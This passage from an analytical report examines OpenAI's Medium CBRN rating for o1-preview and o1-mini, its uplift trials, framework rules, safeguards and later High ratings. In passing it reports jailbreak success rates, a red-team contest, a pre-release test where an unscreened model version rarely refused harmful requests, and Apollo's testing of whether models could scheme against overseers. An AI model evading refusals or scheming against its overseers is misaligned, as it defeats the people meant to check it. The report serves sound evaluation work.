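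Walsh also objected that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario. That objection seems mistaken, because OpenAI based each of the five tasks on a different biological agent and process. It had only one task per stage, though, so the results for any one stage may not apply more widely.

Walsh describes another trial from the same period with broadly similar results. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited 15 groups of three people to plan biological attacks. All of them had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. RAND found no significant difference in quality between the plans made with a chatbot and those made without one. Partway through, it added a team whose members had a lot of experience with language models, and that team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had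 a chatbot. RAND did not name the chatbots it used, so the result can't be tied to a particular model.

#### Expertise and safeguards mixed together

The experts' accuracy gain in the January trial was about three and a half times the students'. Only the experts had the research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so the difference could come from the safeguards or from experts already knowing what to ask.

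Some evidence supports this second explanation. OpenAI observed that participants with the standard version spent considerable time trying to get round its safeguards. A search found refusals or technical errors in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. Since about 90 percent of the students' conversations had neither, refusals probably do not explain the whole gap. The trial could not settle the question because only experts used the research version and only students used the standard one.

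### GPT-4o's trial and its Low rating

OpenAI fixed this flaw in its trial of GPT-4o. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o, or a research version trained to answer dangerous biological questions directly. Everyone answered questions about the five stages of creating a threat.

This design suits the framework's two ratings very well. Comparing the research version with the internet shows what the model can add without safeguards, and comparing it with the standard version shows how much of that help the safeguards remove. OpenAI published nothing like the second comparison for o1-preview or o1-mini.

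OpenAI charted GPT-4o's pass rates without giving the number of participants, the standard for a pass or any test of significance. Its only explanation for the Low rating was that GPT-4o did not advance the creation of biological threats enough to reach the Medium threshold.

Outside readers saw a much larger effect in the chart than this explanation suggests. Righetti estimated that novices passed 20 to 30 percent of the time with the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o's help, and that experts with the internet passed 30 to 50 percent. If he read the chart correctly, novices with GPT-4o did at least as well as experts without it, and probably better.

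This is hard to reconcile with the definition of Low, which covers models about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A tool that doubles people's pass rates is more useful than a search engine, at least for answering the test questions.

OpenAI could defend the Low rating with two arguments, neither of which it made in the card. First, the Medium definition is about experts, so even a large gain among novices does not count towards it. Righetti's figures leave out the experts who used GPT-4o, and if those experts gained little, the Low rating fits the framework's definition. Second, OpenAI could argue that the pass mark was too low to show that an answer would be useful in practice.

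If GPT-4o helped experts about as much as it seems to have helped novices, OpenAI arguably should have rated it Medium in August. GPT-4o would then have been the first Medium model for CBRN, ahead of o1-preview and o1-mini.

### Whether the model or the test changed

GPT-4o and the o1 models were further apart in time than the five weeks between their system cards, so the move from Low to Medium was less sudden than it looks. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-4o in March and released the model in May. Testers first used the o1 models in early August. A real improvement over that period is plausible.

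But OpenAI also changed how it tested for biological risk:

| Model | People randomly assigned to work with or without it | The model's own written answers | CBRN level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes, reported in August | Yes, reported in September for comparison | Low |
| o1-preview | No | Yes, reported in September | Medium |
| o1-mini | No | Yes, reported in September | Medium |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o after a trial that measured how well people did with its help. It rated the o1 models mainly on answers the models wrote without human help, with six experts' impressions as additional evidence for o1-preview. These methods measure different things, so the same model could in principle look Low on one and Medium on the other.

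The questions probably stayed much the same. In September, OpenAI compared the models' answers with those that experts had written during the GPT-4o tests, which would make little sense if the questions were different. But OpenAI had o1-preview grade the September answers with an adjusted marking scheme, so those scores can't be compared directly with the pass rates in the August chart.

OpenAI also revised other tests in the same period. To rate GPT-4o on cybersecurity, it had used 172 challenges, allowing ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use. In September it allowed twelve attempts and up to 60 rounds. For persuasion, it replaced the surveys of political opinion with the forum posts and several other tests.

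#### The scores that barely moved

Results on the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which appears in both system cards, showed no improvement over GPT-4o. Even the pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 69 percent, the same as GPT-4o in August.

GPT-4o's score was about two points lower in September, and the larger number of attempts is unlikely to explain the drop. Extra attempts usually raise a score slightly or leave it unchanged, because a majority vote can correct occasional mistakes. OpenAI may have used a slightly different version of GPT-4o or changed some of the questions, or the drop may be due to chance.

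Small changes like this are common. GPT-4o also took OpenAI's multiple-choice interview questions for research engineers in both months, with 32 attempts each time, and scored 61 percent in August and 59.8 percent in September. If both tests used the same 97 questions, that is a drop from 59 correct answers to 58. A gap of two or three points on the tacit-knowledge test is too small to support a change of level.

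#### The scores that rose sharply

Comparisons within the September card are more informative, because GPT-4o and the o1 models answered the same questions and were marked the same way. GPT-4o's refusals may have exaggerated the o1 models' large lead on the long-form questions, but they can't explain o1-preview's lead on accuracy in the biologists' comparisons, because those used a pre-mitigation GPT-4o.

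Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that o1-preview was better than GPT-4o. It scored much higher on BioLP-bench, and the outside scientists who worked with it gave OpenAI a couple of examples of questions with both peaceful and harmful uses that it answered correctly and GPT-4o had earlier got wrong.

Most of the tests on which o1-preview improved require the model to write out a procedure or find an error in one. The tacit-knowledge test depends more on knowing obscure facts. This pattern fits how OpenAI trained the model, because longer reasoning can help a model organise what it knows but can't supply a fact it never learned. Cloning Scenarios is an exception. Its questions need several steps of reasoning, and o1-preview did no better on them than GPT-4o, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate gain.

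Both the model and the test changed, but there is strong evidence that the written answers really improved. It is less clear that this improvement moved the model across the Medium threshold. OpenAI published no cut-off for any of the biological tests and did not reconsider GPT-4o's level in light of the September results.

#### The comparison that would have settled it

OpenAI could have answered the question by repeating the GPT-4o trial with o1-preview. If experts score *I* on average with the internet, *G* with GPT-4o and *P* with o1-preview, the uplift is *G* − *I* for GPT-4o and *P* − *I* for o1-preview. o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4o is then (*P* − *I*) − (*G* − *I*) = *P* − *G*.

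A large *P* − *G* would show that the model had changed. A large *P* − *I* would support the Medium rating directly, and a large *G* − *I* would suggest that GPT-4o should have been rated Medium too. OpenAI had already collected the data for *I* and *G* in its August trial, so it mainly lacked *P*. A careful repeat would also need a new internet-only group, in case the new participants were more or less skilled than the old ones.

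After the January study, OpenAI described such trials as expensive because of the payments to participants, the software and the security. Participants had to pass a criminal background check, and the experts worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones. Another group of people also learns something about biological threats in each new trial, so OpenAI wanted to keep the number of participants low. But six experts had already spent a week answering these questions with o1-preview. Scoring their answers against those of the internet-only experts from August would have given at least a rough estimate of *P* − *I* without recruiting anyone new.

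## What the rating required, what it left open and what OpenAI did

The Medium rating allowed OpenAI to release o1-preview and o1-mini and to continue developing them, and it did not oblige the company to add any safeguards. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI set three rules that it called safety baselines:

1. OpenAI may release a model only if its level after safeguards is Medium or below.
2. OpenAI may develop a model further only if its level after safeguards is High or below.
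3. OpenAI must harden its security against theft if a model reaches High before safeguards, or if OpenAI forecasts that it will.

The table applies these rules to six combinations of levels.

| Level before safeguards | Level after safeguards | Release | Further development | Hardened security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Medium | Medium | Yes | Yes | Not required |
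| High | Medium | Yes | Yes | Required |
| High | High | No | Yes | Required |
| Critical | High | No | Yes | Required |
| Critical | Critical | No | Only to make the model safer | Required |

The rows for Low and Medium are the same, so OpenAI took on no new duty under the three rules when it rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN after rating GPT-4o Low.

Under the rules, OpenAI could have released even the pre-mitigation o1-preview, because that version was also rated Medium, but it had other reasons not to. It described the baselines as additions to its existing safety work, which included training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring for attempts to get round those refusals.

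A Medium model could create new duties for OpenAI only through a forecast. If OpenAI had predicted in September 2024 that a model would soon reach High, it would have had to prepare hardened security and stronger safeguards by the time one did. OpenAI said that the o1 models' help to experts "may provide a leading indicator", which comes close to such a forecast but gives no date and does not mention High.

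### If OpenAI had rated o1-preview High

Because OpenAI's published tests did not clearly rule out a High rating, it is worth working out what one would have changed.

A High rating would first have affected the release, because OpenAI would have needed safeguards that brought the model back down to Medium. In September, the Safety Advisory Group chose not to treat the models' refusals as grounds for lowering their Medium level. If it had been equally cautious about a High level, o1-preview would have stayed High after safeguards, and OpenAI could not have released it on 12 September. The group might have given safeguards more credit with a release at stake, since the framework sets no standard for how well a safeguard must work.

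If refusals were not enough, OpenAI could have restricted the model to trusted users, which it gives as an example of a potentially effective safeguard. It might, for instance, have given vetted research laboratories access to o1-preview before ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

The security rule would have been harder to satisfy at short notice. It requires hardened security "by the time" a model reaches High, so OpenAI would already have been late if it had learned of a High level only in its last tests before launch. The measures it had in mind included limiting access to a list of named people and running the model only in restricted computing environments. OpenAI acknowledged that such work needs "adequate lead time" and planned to forecast risks for that reason. Its own security team would have judged whether the measures were good enough.

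A High rating would not have stopped work on the full o1, because the framework allows models rated High to be developed further. Employees could probably also have kept using o1-preview internally, since OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact".

The framework includes a worked example of an imaginary model rated High for persuasion. In the example, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership accept the rating and agree on safeguards, and the board does not overrule them. OpenAI protects the model against the people most likely to steal it, in this case foreign disinformation groups. Before launch, outside auditors confirm that the safeguards keep the model at Medium, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". For a CBRN rating, OpenAI would presumably have had to consider theft by terrorist groups and hostile governments.

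If OpenAI had wrongly rated a High model Medium, it would therefore have released the model without having to show that its safeguards reduced the risk or make the model harder to steal.

### The procedures that apply at every level

The framework also contains procedural duties, and OpenAI wrote that these take effect whenever the risk in any category rises. A move from Low to Medium therefore triggers these duties inside the company, even though it does not restrict the model. The table compares the main procedures with what OpenAI made public about the September release.

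| Procedure | What the framework prescribes | What OpenAI reported for o1-preview and o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before, during and after training, including after any major algorithmic breakthrough | Tests throughout training and a final round before launch |
| Scorecard | The Preparedness team updates the levels before and after safeguards | Levels for all four categories |
| Report to the Safety Advisory Group | A monthly report with evidence and possible protective measures | The group reviewed the test results |
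| Case to the leadership | The group's chair sends a draft of next steps and the reasons for them | Nothing specific |
| Decision | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides | Nothing specific, though the release implies approval |
| Board oversight | The board receives the documents and may reverse the decision | The board and its safety committee reviewed the safety assessment |
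| Independent audit | Outside auditors check the scorecard tests, as often as the group specifies | No audit |
| Safety drill | A rehearsal for emergencies, recommended at least once a year | No drill |

The most useful missing document is the case that the group's chair should have sent to the leadership. It would have contained proposed next steps. One of OpenAI's examples of such a step is speeding up security work when it forecasts a rise in risk. With that document, an outsider could tell whether OpenAI treated the Medium rating as a reason to act. The missing audit and drill are weaker grounds for criticism, because OpenAI did not promise an audit for every release and may have held a drill without announcing it.

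Outside organisations tested the models. According to OpenAI, its partners' automated attempts to get round refusals covered dangerous chemical and biological agents, among other subjects. The research nonprofit METR tested how well the models could work autonomously. It received o1-preview on 3 September and finished on 9 September, three days before the release, and could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do. Apollo Research tested whether they could scheme against the people overseeing them. OpenAI did not report that any of these organisations audited its biological tests, which under the framework means repeating them or reviewing how OpenAI ran them.

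### The safeguards at the September launch

OpenAI wrote in the conclusion of its September system card that it had "incorporated commensurate safeguards and safety mitigations" for the new models. It did not explain which safeguards would be commensurate with a Medium rating. The main safeguards it named were training the models to refuse harmful requests and using separate moderation models to catch the worst content. It described both as inherited from earlier models. OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the training data, but its only example was sexually explicit material.

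The models could now reason about OpenAI's safety policies before answering, which seems to have made their refusals much more reliable. The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is safer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 99 | 99.5 | 99 |
| Harder harmful requests | 71.3 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Toxic conversations from a public collection | 94.5 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
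| Attempts by human testers to get round refusals | 86 | 96 | 95 |
| The most effective published methods of getting round refusals | 22 | 84 | 83 |

On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, o1-preview answered 97.6 percent and GPT-4o answered 92.4 percent, so these gains did not come from refusing everything that sounded dangerous.

The scores are less informative about CBRN risk because OpenAI did not report a separate figure for it in these tests. The closest category is help with violent wrongdoing. On the harder requests in that category, both o1 models avoided unsafe answers 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for GPT-4o. The standard requests were too easy to show much, since even the pre-mitigation o1-preview avoided unsafe answers to 92 percent of those about violent wrongdoing. Automated attacks still often got past the refusals, and outside scientists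 found that o1-preview refused dangerous scientific requests inconsistently.

By "commensurate", OpenAI therefore seems to have meant that its existing kinds of safeguard, which now worked better, were sufficient for a Medium rating. The framework required no safeguards at this level, so OpenAI did more than it required. But in September OpenAI did not describe any safeguard designed specifically for CBRN risk.

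Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that the company was being particularly "cautious" in how it introduced o1 to the public because of its advanced capabilities. Benzinga's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI says its latest models pose bioweapons creation risk* relays the newspaper's report but does not specify what the caution consisted of. As Benzinga also reported, Medium was the highest risk level OpenAI had ever assigned, but OpenAI had already given GPT-4o an overall rating of Medium.

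### Review by the board and by governments

Four days after the release, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave more detail about the board's role. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the safety test results and the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether o1 was fit for launch. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI did not say whether either body had asked for changes or discussed the CBRN rating.

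In the same update, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until their safety concerns were addressed. Under the 2023 framework, the full board could already reverse decisions, so the main change was that a smaller group would follow safety matters more closely. OpenAI described the committee's independence as a future step, so the committee may not yet have been independent when it reviewed o1-preview.

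OpenAI also said it was limiting more strictly which employees could see which information and hiring more staff for round-the-clock security. These steps resemble the security measures the framework lists for High models. OpenAI presented the steps as the result of a 90-day review of its safety and security practices and did not connect them to the Medium rating.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had early access to a research version in September, and their role was clearer by December. According to NIST, they ran separate but complementary tests on the full o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before the public release. OpenAI could consider those findings, although its framework did not require it to wait for them.

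### What changed by December

OpenAI described safeguards aimed specifically at CBRN risk for the first time in the o1 series when it released the full o1 in December 2024. In the new system card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards "with a focus on CBRN and Persuasion given these risks recently rose to Medium". It listed several measures:

- removing sensitive CBRN content from the training data
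- new rules for what the model should refuse in this area, and new methods that apply while it is answering
- automated systems that detect unsafe use and then warn the user or block the answer
- more effort to find and suspend people who misuse the model for CBRN or persuasion
- more spending on information security and technical security

This is the best evidence that the Medium rating had practical consequences. OpenAI gave the higher rating as a reason for the work. It called the result a "preliminary mitigation stack" and planned to expand it before any model reached High.

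It is harder to tell how much the measures achieved. OpenAI did not say when it introduced each one or whether it applied them to o1-preview. Filtering the training data could not have helped a model OpenAI had already trained. The pre-mitigation o1 did about as well as o1-preview on the repeated biological tests, so if OpenAI filtered the data for the full o1, the filtering did not noticeably reduce the model's knowledge of biology. This is unsurprising, since much of the knowledge useful for a biological threat is ordinary biology.

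The December tests of refusals mostly covered other subjects. In a public contest run with the AI security company Gray Swan, participants tried to make o1 produce violent content, content about self-harm or malicious code. About 6 percent of their attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once someone got past its refusals, so more of those answers counted as serious violations. The contest did not cover biology, where the same could be true and the extra detail would be more dangerous.

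### Did the Medium level buy time or change nothing?

One view is that a level without special safeguards is still useful because it gives a company time to prepare. Hardened security and reliable monitoring can take months to build, and under OpenAI's rules both should be ready when a model reaches High, so a company that waits until then to start will miss its own deadline. Governments and outside researchers also learn from a Medium rating that the risk is growing while there is still time to respond. OpenAI's December measures fit this view well.

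The opposing view is that the Medium rating changed nothing. OpenAI could have released a model just below High with no safeguards without breaking the framework's release rule. The framework did not require OpenAI to start work on High safeguards when a model became Medium, or to explain why it had not started. If OpenAI had ignored the rating, outsiders could not have identified a commitment it had broken.

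OpenAI's later statements gave some support to both views. It dropped the Low and Medium levels in April 2025, saying they had not been "operationally involved" in its preparedness work. But four months earlier, it had cited the rise to Medium as a reason for strengthening its safeguards. The two statements are compatible if "operationally involved" refers only to decisions about whether to release or develop a model, but they are hard to reconcile if it refers to all of OpenAI's preparedness work.

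In the April revision, OpenAI also wrote that until then "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It believed that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks. This explains why it had not made safeguards a condition of releasing a Medium model. The safety of the September release therefore depended mainly on OpenAI being right about the models' limitations, including that they could not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

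OpenAI acted as the warning view describes, but what it had promised to do fits the label view. A Medium rating could have been a stronger warning if it had required OpenAI to do something small, such as publish a plan for High safeguards within a few months. Without such a requirement, the warning's value depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on it.

### Whether the rating was a leading indicator

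OpenAI's later assessments moved in the direction that its September remark suggested.

| Date | Model or announcement | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium |
| December 2024 | o1 | Medium |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, but close to High |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| June 2025 | Forecast for upcoming models | High expected |
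| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |

Over five months, OpenAI rated o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and deep research Medium, though the later models were more capable. Medium covered too wide a range to show that the risk was growing or how close a model was to High. OpenAI warned more clearly in the text of the deep research system card that its models were on the verge of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future.

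Once OpenAI expected a model to reach High, the framework's rules about forecasts required it to have stronger security and safeguards ready by the time one did. Its release rule had not changed by then. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), published on 7 February, repeated that the company could release only models that were Medium or below after safeguards.

#### The new framework of April 2025

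In April 2025, before any of its models had reached High in biology, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and replaced the CBRN category with one for biological and chemical threats. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it could not study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

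After these changes, o1-preview could not have received either of its Medium ratings, because the framework no longer covered persuasion and no longer had a separate level for models that help experts with known biological threats. If OpenAI released the same model under the new rules, it would report the test results and conclude that the model was below High.

The revision kept part of what a Medium rating could do. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal finding. This is more useful than a level with no duties attached, because it specifies an action. But OpenAI decides when a threshold is likely to be crossed, and the public no longer sees a rating change when that happens. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer thezvi called OpenAI's list of changes incomplete and warned readers not to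 rely on it.

The new rules are stricter for models that reach High. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must write a report that identifies how someone could use it to cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how well they work. These safeguards may include refusals that are hard to get round, monitoring that catches misuse in time, or access limited to trusted people. OpenAI also used refusals and monitoring for o1, but the 2023 framework did not require it to show that a Medium model's safeguards were effective enough.

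The new framework also allows OpenAI to release a High model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whereas the old one barred the release of any model that was still High after safeguards. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk and remain more protective than the other company.

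#### The first model treated as High

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High and that it was putting safeguards in place. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. The concern was that models would help novices create known threats. Axios noted that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of biological weapon.

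A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. In its announcement, *ChatGPT agent*, the company said that as a precaution it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, and it activated the safeguards that this level requires. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

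About ten months passed between the Medium rating and the first model treated as High. OpenAI used some of this time to prepare, first with the December safeguards and then with the work it announced in June 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the June preparations as an example of the framework working as intended. According to OpenAI, they included stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls.

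#### How much the sequence proves

OpenAI's later ratings matched its September remark, but it was a safe prediction. OpenAI wrote only that the capability "may" be a leading indicator, which could hardly have turned out to be wrong. Models were improving quickly in many fields in 2024, so someone who had never seen the biological tests could also have predicted that later models would be rated higher.

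OpenAI also changed the definition of High in 2025, so that it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. This counts everything chatbots have added since then, so High is easier to reach than if OpenAI compared each new model with the chatbots people already had. Part of the move from Medium to High may therefore reflect the new definition. The change was probably not decisive, because OpenAI had already warned in February, under the old definition, that its models were close to High.

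The September remark was based on the idea that models would help experts first and non-experts later. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without proof that the second step had happened, and Active Site's laboratory trial that summer did not provide any. So the September rating was an early sign that OpenAI would become more concerned about novices, but the evidence that novices had become more capable in the laboratory was still weak.

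### OpenAI's biological rating in late 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and both are High for biological and chemical capability, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biological tests for High and for Critical. The main open question in OpenAI's ratings has therefore moved from whether a model can help novices enough to be High, as in September 2024, to whether it can reach Critical by helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats or by carrying out the whole production process itself.

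Outsiders now examine the biological safeguards more closely than they did for o1-preview. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of the model over the three weeks before its release. One early version, which lacked the separate software that screens conversations for biological danger, rarely refused one set of harmful requests. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The versions with all the planned safeguards had refused them throughout. Such testing can find a weakness in one layer of protection even when another layer covers it. OpenAI described no such layer-by-layer test of biological safeguards for o1-preview and o1-mini.

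OpenAI still bases these ratings on the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI published a separate document about its legal duties in May 2026, it wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, links to the April 2025 revision as the current framework, although Constantin has reported that OpenAI is rewriting it.
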